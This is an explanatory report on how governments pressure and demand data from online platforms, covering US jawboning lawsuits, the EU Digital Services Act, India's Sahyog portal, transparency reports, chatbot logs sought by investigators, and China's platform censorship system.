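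Rosado and Hines faced the same difficulty because Facebook had its own explanation in each case. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told Fortune (2025) that it removed the Chicago group for breaking its rules against "coordinated harm". If a judge had accepted that explanation, Rosado might have lost on traceability, as Hines did.

Her evidence was much better, though. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) quotes the ruling on how Facebook treated the group before the government got involved. Out of thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments, Facebook's moderators had removed only five items, and they had told Rosado that these "don't hurt your group". Yet Facebook disabled the whole group two days after Laura Loomer complained, and Bondi and Noem both publicly credited the Justice Department. Bondi also told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple. These statements left Rosado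 with little need to prove that the officials had caused the removal.

The officials' statements also helped the plaintiffs show a risk of future harm, the second requirement that Hines had failed to meet. Noem wrote that platforms "must be PROACTIVE" against people who expose agents' identities, and promised to prosecute those people. The plaintiffs alleged in their complaint that neither official had withdrawn her demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for 'Coercing' the Suppression of ICE Videos*. Facebook and Apple therefore still had a reason to keep the group and the app offline.

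The parties couldn't agree on the wording of an injunction, so Alonso based it on the one the Seventh Circuit issued against Sheriff Dart in *Backpage*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (5 May 2026) forbids the defendants and their staff to "demand or pressure" Facebook to suppress the group, or to threaten Facebook with sanctions for reinstating the group. The same terms protect Eyes Up from pressure on Apple. The order covers much less speech than the Missouri decree, but it is stricter in that it prohibits any demand or pressure, while the decree prohibits threats and attempts to direct or veto a platform's decisions.

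The order also required the government's lawyers to notify Meta and Apple of it within a week, including each person there whom officials had contacted about the removals. This was sensible because a company that removed something out of fear is more likely to restore it if the people who were threatened know that a judge has blocked the threat.

But Alonso couldn't make Facebook or Apple restore anything, because they weren't defendants and have their own First Amendment right to decide what they carry. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that the government had already won by keeping both tools offline for months. That is a little too gloomy, since the ruling should make other officials more careful. But it is right about the Chicago group, which members had used to follow immigration agents around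 the city in the autumn of 2025. Facebook had disabled the group nearly seven months before the injunction.

The government asked Alonso to dismiss the case in June, and he refused on 4 August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case. On 12 November 2026 the government agreed to a permanent injunction, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*, an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) also reports the settlement. This concession is more informative than the one in *Murthy*, because the government gave in to opponents it disagreed with, after losing twice. But it came eight days before the deadline for exchanging evidence, so no trial will examine what officials said privately to Apple and Facebook.

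### Why secret pressure is hardest to challenge

Together, the two cases give officials a perverse incentive to keep their demands to platforms private. If Bondi had made the same demand by telephoning Facebook and kept quiet about it, Rosado would have received a notice about "coordinated harm". She might have suspected government involvement because of Loomer's post, but she would have had no statement from Bondi to show the judge, and her case would have looked much more like Hines's.

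Lakier observes that often only the official and the company know that the government was involved. People who do suspect it must describe specific facts that make coercion plausible before they can obtain the government's emails, but those facts are usually in the emails. Nearly all of the recent jawboning cases that Lakier collected failed before the plaintiffs could demand any documents. The NRA avoided this problem in *Vullo* only because a confidential source had told it some of what happened. Even the *Murthy* plaintiffs began with officials' public statements about working with platforms, which the decree describes as "boasting".

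The company that received the threat would have a much easier case. It knows what the official said, and under Lakier's reading of *Murthy* it wouldn't have to show that the threat changed its behaviour, because the threat itself interferes with its editorial freedom. But companies rarely sue, since regulators can hold up their mergers, audit their taxes and open investigations.

Jawboning is harder to prove in court when it involves AI, because no user loses a post or gets a notice when a chatbot's answers change. Someone who noticed that a chatbot had become more guarded about immigration raids would struggle to show that an official caused the change or that it injured anyone in particular.

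### What a successful plaintiff can get

Victims of federal jawboning can rarely get compensation. Congress let people sue state and local officials for damages when those officials violate constitutional rights, which is how the NRA could seek money from Vullo. Congress never passed an equivalent law for federal officials, and the Supreme Court has refused to allow such suits for free speech claims. So Rosado couldn't have obtained damages from Bondi for the lost months, even if the violation was clear.

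Plaintiffs are left with injunctions, which only restrict what officials do next. As Lakier points out, this gives people little reason to sue, because the harm is usually over by the time they discover it. An official who wants a post taken down for the three weeks before an election can succeed before a judge has read the complaint.

The lack of damages also makes standing harder to prove, because a person who seeks money for a past injury doesn't have to show that it will happen again. The Supreme Court accepted that Hines might be able to link some past restrictions to the government, but rejected her claim because she couldn't show a risk of new ones. If she could have sued federal officials for damages, her weak evidence of that link might have been enough to give her standing. Lakier suggests that Congress allow such suits. Officials would probably still raise qualified immunity, the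 defence that saved Vullo from paying, but a judge would at least have a reason to decide whether they had broken the law.

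## How do the European Union and India send removal demands to platforms?

Kassandra Rosado could link the loss of her Facebook group to the government only because officials boasted about it. In the European Union and India, officials can demand a post's removal through a written legal procedure, which leaves a record of who made the demand and on what grounds. The two systems differ most in whether the person who wrote the post sees that record.

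The EU's procedure is in the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and the laws of the 27 member states, and regulates what happens once somebody thinks a post breaks one of them.

### Orders and notices in the EU

Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers removal orders from courts and administrative authorities. The authority can be a police force, so an order needs a judge only if national law requires one. Under the text the Council of the EU published in 2022, an order must cite its legal basis, explain why the post is illegal, give its exact location, and tell the company and the user how to challenge the order. The order should normally apply only in the country that issued it. It can apply in other countries if the post breaks EU law itself, or if the authority thinks the rights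 at stake require it.

Article 9 requires the platform to report whether and when it complied with the order, but the duty to comply comes from the law behind the order, not from Article 9. The platform must also tell the user about the order and the reasons for it, no later than when it removes the post. Authorities can delay this notice, for instance during a criminal investigation.

Anyone can also send a platform a notice that a post is illegal, but Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that a national regulator has approved. There were more than 70 of them by May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). The platform still decides for itself whether a flagged post is illegal.

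A flagger must be independent of platforms, but the Act doesn't require it to be independent of governments. Ireland's media regulator accepts some public bodies as flaggers and has approved the country's central bank to report financial scams, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Trusted flaggers*. Under the Act's preamble, flaggers can include police units that look for terrorist content. So a government body can send a priority notice without issuing an order. To limit misuse, the Act requires flaggers to publish yearly reports and lets regulators revoke their status for sending poor notices.

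A notice can also expose a platform to liability. A platform isn't liable for a user's illegal post that it doesn't know about. Under Article 16, a precise notice from anyone counts as knowledge if a diligent company could see that the post was illegal without detailed legal analysis. A platform that then leaves the post up may be liable for it. A notice about a borderline post doesn't have this effect, though a cautious company may remove the post anyway, as Kreimer expected of internet providers.

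### What the user can do

When a platform removes a post because of a notice or under its own rules, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the law or rule that the post broke and disclose whether a notice led to the removal. It names the sender of the notice only where "strictly necessary".

The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software. After that, the user can take the dispute to an independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide and charges the user little or nothing. Its decision doesn't bind the platform. The user can also sue at any stage. If the removal followed an Article 9 order, the user has to challenge the order itself, through whatever appeal national law provides.

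These rules would have helped Rosado only if the Justice Department had used them. Suppose a European minister calls Facebook and persuades it to remove a group under Facebook's own rules. The minister has sent neither an order nor a formal notice, so the statement of reasons might mention only "coordinated harm", as Facebook's explanation did in Chicago. Article 17 requires the platform to give the facts it relied on, which arguably include the call, but the user could not tell if the platform left it out.

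### The Commission and the American objection

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and free expression. They must then reduce those risks, for instance by changing their rules or ranking algorithms. The Commission can demand documents, inspect offices and algorithms, and fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

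The Act gives the Commission no general power to order the removal of a particular post. In a public security or health crisis, the Commission can require platforms to act for three months at a time, but the platforms choose the measures and the Commission must publish its decision. But the platforms' duty to reduce risks also covers lawful speech, because a legal post can still damage public debate.

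American critics focus on this duty. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in a staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, that the Act exports European censorship. Large platforms mostly apply one set of rules worldwide, so if the Commission gets them to tighten those rules, they will remove Americans' posts too. The Commission replied that the Act applies only within the EU and does not require platforms to remove lawful content.

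The reply is accurate about removal orders but doesn't address the point about worldwide rules. Still, the Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers, not for leaving posts up.

A letter from August 2024 is a better example for the critics. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the Act, wrote to X's owner, Elon Musk, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on the platform. Breton reminded Musk of X's legal duties and of the Commission's open investigation into the company. The Commission said afterwards that he hadn't agreed the letter with its president. This was jawboning by an official with power over the company, and a US court applying *NRA v. Vullo* might well have treated it as a threat. The Act didn't authorise the letter, but the possibility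 of a large fine made it more intimidating.

### India's two routes

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act allows the central government to block content for reasons such as national security, public order and relations with foreign states. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) explains that orders come from either the technology ministry or the broadcasting ministry. Under rules from 2009, a committee of officials examines each request and should hear from the platform or the author, except in an emergency. The rules also keep requests confidential. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine, and the penalty can include up to seven years in prison. India's Supreme Court upheld the blocking power in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), partly because of its procedural safeguards.

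Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what their users post (safe harbour). Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform loses this protection if it fails to remove unlawful content after the government notifies it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India*. The accompanying Rule 3(1)(d) covers more kinds of speech than Section 69A, including defamation, and requires no hearing. In February 2026 the government cut the time to comply with these notices from 36 hours to three.

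Since October 2024, officials have been able to send the notices through Sahyog, the home ministry's online portal. By April 2025 it connected 65 companies with officers from every state and seven central agencies, according to Drishti IAS's *HC Upholds Validity of Sahyog Portal*, so a state police force can send a demand to a global platform without going through a ministry in Delhi.

### X Corp's challenge to Sahyog

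X Corp, the company behind X, asked the Karnataka High Court in 2025 to stop officials using Section 79(3)(b) in this way. It relied on *Shreya Singhal* and argued that only Section 69A, with its safeguards, lets officials order a platform to block content. It said Section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its immunity.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the petition on 24 September 2025. He held that Rule 3(1)(d) is a valid duty of care for platforms (Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey, *Due Diligence over Due Process?*). He described Sahyog as "an instrument of public good" and warned against importing American free speech doctrine into Indian law (Bose, 2025, *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil*). The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accuses the 351-page judgment of "paying lip service" to the constitution's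 limits on restricting speech.

The ruling makes sense formally, because a company that ignores a notice loses only its immunity and can still defend the post in court. Rhode Island's supreme court reasoned similarly about book distributors before the US Supreme Court reversed it in *Bantam Books*. But few companies will risk liability for a stranger's post, especially with three hours to decide. X seems right that if a notice gets the same result as a blocking order, officials can choose whether to follow the safeguards in Section 69A.

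X appealed and told the court that it had complied with more than 91 per cent of the government's removal requests in the first half of 2025, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X offered the figure to rebut the judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law. The figure also suggests that even a company suing the government rarely refuses its requests.

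On 22 July 2026, India's Supreme Court froze the appeal and three other challenges after the government asked it to take over all four cases, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether Section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). The Bombay High Court then adjourned two of the frozen cases indefinitely, including one brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

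The freeze pauses the lawsuits but not the portal, so officials can keep sending notices while the challengers wait. The Gujarat High Court had directed X to join Sahyog. On 14 August, X asked the court to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

### The two systems compared

| | EU order (Article 9) | EU trusted flagger notice (Article 22) | India, Section 69A | India, Section 79(3)(b) |
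|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may issue it | Courts and authorities with power under national or EU law | Organisations that a national regulator has approved | The central government | Authorised central and state officials, including police |
| Is a judge involved first? | Only if national law requires it | No | No, a committee of officials decides | No |
| Is the user told? | Yes, sometimes after a delay | Yes if the platform acts, but usually without the flagger's name | Only if officials trace the user and offer a hearing | The law requires no message |
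| Is the demand published? | No, only yearly totals | No, but the platform's reasons go into a public database | No, it is confidential | No |
| What does refusal cost? | Penalties under the law behind the order | Possible liability if the post is clearly illegal | A fine and up to seven years in prison | Loss of immunity for the post |

The EU and Indian systems are more similar than their reputations suggest. Neither requires a judge to approve a demand in advance, and both use the threat of liability to get platforms to act on notices. But in the EU a notice removes the platform's immunity only if the content is fairly obviously illegal, while in India an official's assertion that it is illegal can be enough. EU users are also supposed to be told why a post was removed and to have somewhere to complain.

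### Does legal form reduce abuse?

Under the Digital Services Act, a European authority that orders a removal must name a law and explain how the post breaks it, which the Rhode Island commission never did. The user can then use that explanation to challenge the order. This should discourage officials from ordering the removal of posts merely because the posts embarrass them, but that is an inference from the text of the Act, and it doesn't establish how many lawful posts European platforms remove as a precaution.

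The evidence that legal form makes large-scale removal easier comes mostly from India. Meta restricted nearly three times as much content there in late 2025 as a year earlier, according to Singh's August 2026 article for The News Minute, *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*. Some of that content was surely illegal, and Meta also receives demands by other routes, so the increase doesn't prove abuse. The individual cases are more worrying. Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, received two police demands through X. In one, the police said a video of religious pilgrims blocking a highway promoted violence.

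Gupta said that police inspectors had sent both demands, and that senior officers in the two districts told him they knew nothing about the demands. A rule change in November 2025 had reserved Section 79(3)(b) notices for more senior officials, which in the police means a deputy inspector general or above. If Gupta is right, either the inspectors ignored the rule or a senior official approved the demands without telling the district commanders. Gupta found out only because X forwarded the demands to him, which Indian law didn't require.

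Putting removal demands in legal form seems to reduce abuse only when the person affected sees the demand and can ask someone independent to review it. Otherwise, it mostly makes removal easier, because officials no longer have to persuade anyone. India's experience also suggests that safeguards on one route do little good if officials can get the same result by another. Section 69A provides for a committee, written reasons and a hearing, but an officer can avoid all three by sending a notice through Sahyog. The EU has a milder version of this problem, because an official who doesn't want to justify an Article 9 order can still telephone the platform.

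## What data do governments obtain from platforms, and what do transparency reports show?

Governments also ask platforms who their users are and what those users have written. In the first half of 2025 they sent Meta 374,516 requests for user data, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Most such requests take a legal form, and the largest platforms have published counts of them for more than a decade. These counts are good evidence of how often governments ask for data but weaker evidence of how much they get, and they rarely include informal pressure, such as a telephone call about a post.

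### How US agencies get data

The easiest way for an agency to get data is to buy it. Data brokers gather phone locations, browsing histories and shopping records, often from apps and advertising companies, and sell them to businesses and governments. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's past locations. Some agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to location data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency took that position in a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, and added that it had let its staff search Americans' locations in such data five times in two and a half years.

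When an agency buys data instead of demanding it from a platform, it doesn't need a judge's approval, and the platform can't refuse, warn the user or count the purchase in its transparency report. In June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups complained to a federal judge that agencies collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it, outside any statutory framework, according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026).

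An agency usually needs a legal instrument to obtain data that only the platform holds. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 sets most of the rules for criminal investigations and requires stronger evidence for more revealing data. Apple and Google publish guides to what each instrument can compel them to disclose. The table lists the instruments from least to most judicial control, except for Section 702, which works differently.

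| | Who approves it | What it can reach | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase from a data broker | The agency itself | Whatever brokers sell, such as phone locations | No |
| Subpoena | Often no judge | Name, contact details, some internet addresses | Usually, unless a court or the law forbids it |
| National security letter | The FBI, without a judge | Name, address, length of service, billing records | Only if the gag order ends |
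| Court order | A judge, on reasonable grounds to think the data is relevant | Records about messages, such as sender, recipient and time | Usually, unless a court or the law forbids it |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Content, such as emails, photos and documents | Usually, unless a court or the law forbids it |
| Section 702 | A special court approves the programme's rules each year, and agencies choose the targets | Messages and records of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans | Only if prosecutors use the data against them |

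Agencies can obtain little data with a subpoena, but a name is often all they want. In its summonses to Meta about the Pennsylvania community-watch group, the Department of Homeland Security sought only enough information to identify the people involved, not their messages.

The warrant requirement for content comes partly from companies. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 let agencies get emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant, but the ruling is binding in only four states. The big platforms chose to insist on a warrant nationwide. In doing so they resisted the government, but this also means that some of Americans' privacy depends on company policy.

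Apple promises to tell users about a demand for their data unless the law or a court forbids it. Courts often forbid it, which limits the protection such promises give. US authorities sent Meta 81,064 requests in the first half of 2025, and 77.3 per cent of them came with an order not to tell the user.

A company can also hand over data voluntarily if it believes somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. US agencies made 1,143 emergency requests to Apple in the second half of 2025, and Apple provided data for 856 of them. An agency that doesn't have a warrant yet can ask a company to copy an account and keep the copy for 90 days. Apple did this for 26,224 accounts at the request of US agencies in the same six months.

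US warrants can require companies to hand over data they store abroad. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 5,587 demands for consumer data from US law enforcement, including 115 warrants for content stored outside the United States.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies target hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

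In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, that described a programme code-named PRISM and listed nine companies that supplied it with data, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. According to one slide, the National Security Agency collected data "directly from the servers" of these companies, but the companies denied this. A government oversight board explained in 2014 that the government sends a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company must hand over messages to and from it.

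At least one company, Yahoo, had resisted. It challenged its orders under an earlier version of the law and lost in a secret court in 2008. The government then threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, which Yahoo couldn't tell its users about until the government released the documents in 2014. PRISM therefore involved more coercion than the telephone companies' voluntary handover of call records in the 2000s, but customers were just as unable to object.

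Congress let Section 702, a US government surveillance programme, expire on 12 June 2026. Attempts to extend it temporarily had failed "in bipartisan fashion", according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Critics object mainly to the programme's effect on Americans who write to foreigners. McKinney (2026) writes in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that it "routinely sweeps in Americans' emails, messages, and calls" without a warrant.

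The expiry didn't stop the collection, so the victory was smaller than McKinney's title suggests. The special court authorises the programme a year at a time, and the law allows collection to continue until the current authorisation runs out. McDaniel reports that companies must still hand over data until then. Some members of Congress feared that a company would refuse and go to court, but campaigners on all sides expected such a challenge to fail. In *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, a Brennan Center for Justice explainer updated in October, Goitein (2026) still describes reform as overdue.

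### How transparency reports began, and the limits on them

In a transparency report, a company regularly publishes how many government demands it received and how it answered them. Google began publishing these reports in 2010, with figures going back to the second half of 2009, when it received 12,539 requests. Microsoft, Apple, Facebook and Yahoo had followed by the end of 2013, according to MPR News' *Governments mining Google for more personal data* (2013). By then, the documents leaked by Snowden had given all these companies a reason to show that they weren't volunteering data.

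National security demands were harder to report. When Google first published figures for national security letters, in 2013, it could give only ranges such as 0–999 a year. The FBI and the Justice Department worried that exact numbers might reveal information about investigations, according to IT Pro's *Google to publish limited details on FBI data requests*. In January 2014 the government agreed with several companies on ranges for reporting these letters and FISA orders. Congress wrote a version of these ranges into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

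A company may now report national security demands in wide bands that separate the types of demand or in narrower bands that combine them. Apple uses bands of 500 and reports each type separately. OpenAI combines all types in a single band of 250, and reported 0–249 demands for the second half of 2025. Anthropic uses the narrowest band, 100, which requires it to report annually and after a one-year delay. It reported 0–99 demands for 2024. Because these bands start at zero, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic received any national security demands.

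Twitter sued in October 2014 for the right to publish exact figures. The Ninth Circuit applied the strictest test courts use for limits on speech and ruled against Twitter in March 2023. The judges concluded, partly from classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers never saw, that exact figures would help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

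The government's argument makes sense for a small messaging service. If the service reported no orders for five years and then forty, its more suspicious users might well leave. The argument is less convincing for Google or Apple, because an adversary would learn very little from forty more orders.

Secrecy can also keep a whole type of demand out of the reports. In December 2023 Senator Wyden disclosed that governments were asking Apple and Google for records of push notifications, the alerts that apps send to phones through the two companies' servers. Apple said that the US government had forbidden it to reveal these requests, and its earlier reports gave readers no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Apple now publishes the number of requests it receives, and US agencies made 192 in the second half of 2025.

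### What the companies report

The table below gives worldwide figures where a company publishes them and leaves out US national security demands. The Google row comes from Google's *Global requests for user information*. Meta's share comes from Voronoi, a website for data graphics. The totals for the two AI developers are the sum of their separate counts of content requests, requests for other records, and emergency requests.

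| Company | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests that led to some disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–June 2024 | 236,520 | 510,794 covered by requests | 82% |
| Meta | January–June 2025 | 374,516 | Not in Meta's summary | 78.7% |
| Apple (account requests only) | July–December 2025 | 32,240 | 95,241 named in requests | 84% |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 309 | 392 with data disclosed | 68% |
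| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 22 | 63 named in requests | 41% |

These rows can't be used to rank the companies. Apple's account figures exclude 29,948 requests about devices, many of which concern lost or stolen phones. OpenAI counts only the accounts whose data it disclosed, while Apple counts all those that a government named. Anthropic's 41 per cent is 9 requests out of 22, too few to show much about how hard the company resists.

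A company's own figures over time are more informative. OpenAI's disclosures, including *Trust & transparency*, show that it received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, 309 a year later and 794 in the first half of 2026. Requests for content, meaning what users typed or what ChatGPT answered, rose from 13 to 75 to 146. OpenAI's totals are still far smaller than Google's, but Google's grew from 12,539 requests in the first half-year it counted to almost nineteen times as many in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's small totals therefore don't mean that governments will continue to make few requests for chatbot data.

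The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026) reports a tally of Apple, Google and Meta's US figures by Proton, which sells encrypted email. Proton concluded that the three companies had disclosed data from more than 3.5 million accounts in a decade, or 6.7 million including FISA requests. I would not put much weight on either total.

The upward trend in disclosures is well supported because it appears in each company's own figures, although companies count accounts differently, the same account can appear in several reports, and Proton gains customers when people worry about surveillance. Meta replied that the number of requests it fulfils has remained consistent, which is hard to reconcile with Proton's finding that Meta disclosed data from 668 per cent more accounts, unless Meta meant the proportion of requests.

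### From requests to a percentage

In the second half of 2025, US agencies sent Apple 16,809 account requests, which named 52,948 accounts, or about three per request. Just over half of the requests were search warrants, and 40.6 per cent were subpoenas, which often don't need a judge's approval. Apple provided data in response to 15,276 requests, or 91 per cent. That percentage combines 7,845 requests for which Apple provided content with 7,431 for which it provided only other records, such as names or connection data.

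Apple's 91 per cent figure counts every request that produced some data, even if Apple did not answer it in full, so it does not show that agencies got 91 per cent of what they wanted. Apple challenged part of a request, or rejected the whole of it, 3,043 times, but only 1,533 requests ended with no disclosure. At least 1,510 of the requests that Apple challenged therefore still produced some data.

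The percentage leaves out several other things that a user might want to know:

- How broad each request was. In the same period Vietnam sent Apple just six requests about devices, but they named 19,902 devices.
- How far Apple narrowed a request. An agency that asked for five years of email and got one month counts as having received data.
- How many of the account holders knew. Apple doesn't break the figure down by whether it was free to tell them.
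- What the government obtained in other ways. The 91 per cent excludes purchases from brokers and all national security demands. FISA orders for content, of which Apple received between 500 and 999, covered at least 77,500 accounts.

Google disclosed at least some data in response to 76 per cent of government requests for user data in late 2010, 60 per cent in late 2016 and 82 per cent in early 2024. Google may have become more compliant since 2016, or governments may have learned to write requests that its lawyers accept.

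Outsiders also have to trust that the companies count correctly. Google has corrected the number of accounts in its FISA figures for a four-year period, and nobody outside Google and the government could have found the error. Companies can also delay publication. Meta postponed its user-data figures for the second half of 2025 when it changed its reporting schedule, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Christopher Parsons studied telecommunications companies' reports in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (2019) and found them only partly effective. Companies sometimes improved their reports, but governments didn't necessarily reveal more about their own activities as a result.

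### Records of removals

Companies publish separate counts of what they remove for governments, and these require even more careful interpretation. Meta restricted 84.6 million items under local laws in the second half of 2024 and 35 million in the first half of 2025. Most of the fall came from a decline in automated blocking in Indonesia, so the total is weak evidence of how other governments behaved.

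Meta's count covers only content that broke a local law without breaking Meta's own rules. If an official complains about a post and a moderator removes it for violating Facebook's rules, the removal doesn't belong in the count. The Chicago Facebook group would be missing for this reason. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, separates the two kinds of removal. Tumblr received about 170 government takedown demands in the first half of 2025, and it removed something solely because of the demand in only 4 per cent of cases.

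Lumen, an archive developed at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, collects takedown notices, so researchers can see who asked for a removal and why, details that aggregate totals omit. In April 2023 the news site Rest of World used Lumen to find that Twitter had fully complied with 808 of 971 government and court demands in Elon Musk's first six months as owner. But companies contribute voluntarily, and Twitter stopped sending its notices that month. Most of the archive also concerns copyright rather than government demands.

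The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send their statements of reasons for moderation decisions to a public database, which opened in September 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), analysed all 353 million records that eight large social networks submitted in the first 100 days and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the most inconsistent. Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), examined 131 million records and concluded that the database's design leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose.

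The database, the largest public record of moderation in the world, has a more basic gap for anyone studying governments. It leaves out removals that European authorities formally order under Article 9, because those removals don't require a statement of reasons.

Informal pressure rarely appears in any of these sources. Transparency reports count formal demands, Lumen holds the notices that companies choose to send, and a record in the EU database need not mention a phone call from a minister. Meta's EU reports are a partial exception, because they include requests from member states to act on posts that break Meta's own rules as well as those that break local law. They would include a request sent through a recognised channel, but probably not a phone call to an executive. A low number of government demands is therefore poor evidence that a government is not pressuring a platform.

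### Chatbot logs

Chatbot conversations give investigators a new kind of record. A search history shows that someone looked up a drug or a law, while a chat log may also show why, what they planned to do next, which documents they uploaded, and how they responded to advice. People write to friends this way too, but a friend can delete the messages or warn the sender that police have asked for them. A chatbot conversation has no second person who could do either, and the company may hold the only copy besides the user's.

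OpenAI and Anthropic both treat prompts and answers as content, which US agencies would normally need a warrant to obtain. Congress wrote the 1986 Act with messages between people in mind, so courts may still have to decide how far it applies to conversations with a program.

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT users' data. Homeland Security investigators in Maine were trying to identify the administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared some prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators asked OpenAI who had entered the prompts and what else that person had discussed with ChatGPT. They had already identified the suspect by other means.

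The method is open to abuse because it starts with words and identifies whoever typed them. Police have used similar "keyword warrants" to ask Google who searched for a particular address, and in 2023 Colorado's supreme court let prosecutors use the results of one. An agency could in principle ask a chatbot company to identify everyone who had sought help organising a particular protest. A judge might refuse such a warrant as too broad, but the users would be unlikely to know about the request.

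Investigators can sometimes obtain chatbot conversations without asking the developer. In 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, searched a student's phone with his permission and found a ChatGPT conversation about vandalising cars. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), federal agents seized documents that a defendant had created with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, while preparing his defence, and the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect them. Neither search would add to the developers' counts of government requests, because investigators didn't need to request anything from OpenAI or Anthropic. Parties to civil lawsuits can also seek chat logs, and OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure for their requests.

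Chatbot companies also report users to the authorities without waiting for a government request. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic made 15,079.

Voluntary reports to police about other subjects are harder to assess. Anthropic tells users that it answers government requests only when they come with valid legal process or in an emergency. But Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* reports that the company's consumer privacy policy, in force since July 2026, also lets it share conversations with police on its own initiative if it has a "good faith belief" that this is necessary. Such a disclosure could save a life, but it would be missing from Anthropic's count of government requests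 because no government would have asked for it.

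## How does China make private platforms enforce state policy?

Most of China's large platforms are private companies, but they need the state's permission to operate and are responsible for what their users write. A platform that ignores a removal notice can lose its whole business, whereas in India it would risk its immunity only for that post. Chinese platforms therefore do much of the country's online censorship themselves, at their own expense.

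The main regulator of China's private platforms is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a government agency that is also the office of a Communist Party commission. The CAC can license a company, send it orders, fine it and own part of it at the same time.

### From licence to penalty

The system has six parts.

1. Licensing: a company needs a licence or registration to run a website or app, and a separate licence to carry news. The CAC has since added a registration for public chatbots.
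2. Liability: a company that finds banned content among its users' posts must stop it spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities.
3. Real names: users must verify their identity, usually through a phone number. When microblogs introduced the checks in 2012, more than 40 per cent of new users of Weibo, a network similar to X, failed them, according to GISWatch. A company that serves unverified users can now lose its app or its licence, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains.
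4. Directives: the CAC and other agencies tell companies what to remove, or which subjects to watch.
5. In-house censors: software scans posts, and employees decide what to do with the ones it flags.
6. Penalties: officials can warn a company, fine it, suspend its service, order app stores to drop its app, or close it.

The best evidence on how state directives reach the censors comes from Weibo. A former employee gave the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) several hundred pages of internal orders from 2011 to 2014. According to CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016), a government relations specialist at Weibo's parent company, Sina, received demands through messaging apps and passed them to the censorship managers. Some demands named the accounts and posts to remove. The specialist also attended government meetings about general guidelines and returned with what the employee called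 "some very vague orders". The Cyberspace Administration of China had the most authority, but the employee said that even the agriculture ministry could get posts taken down. Sina declined to verify the documents.

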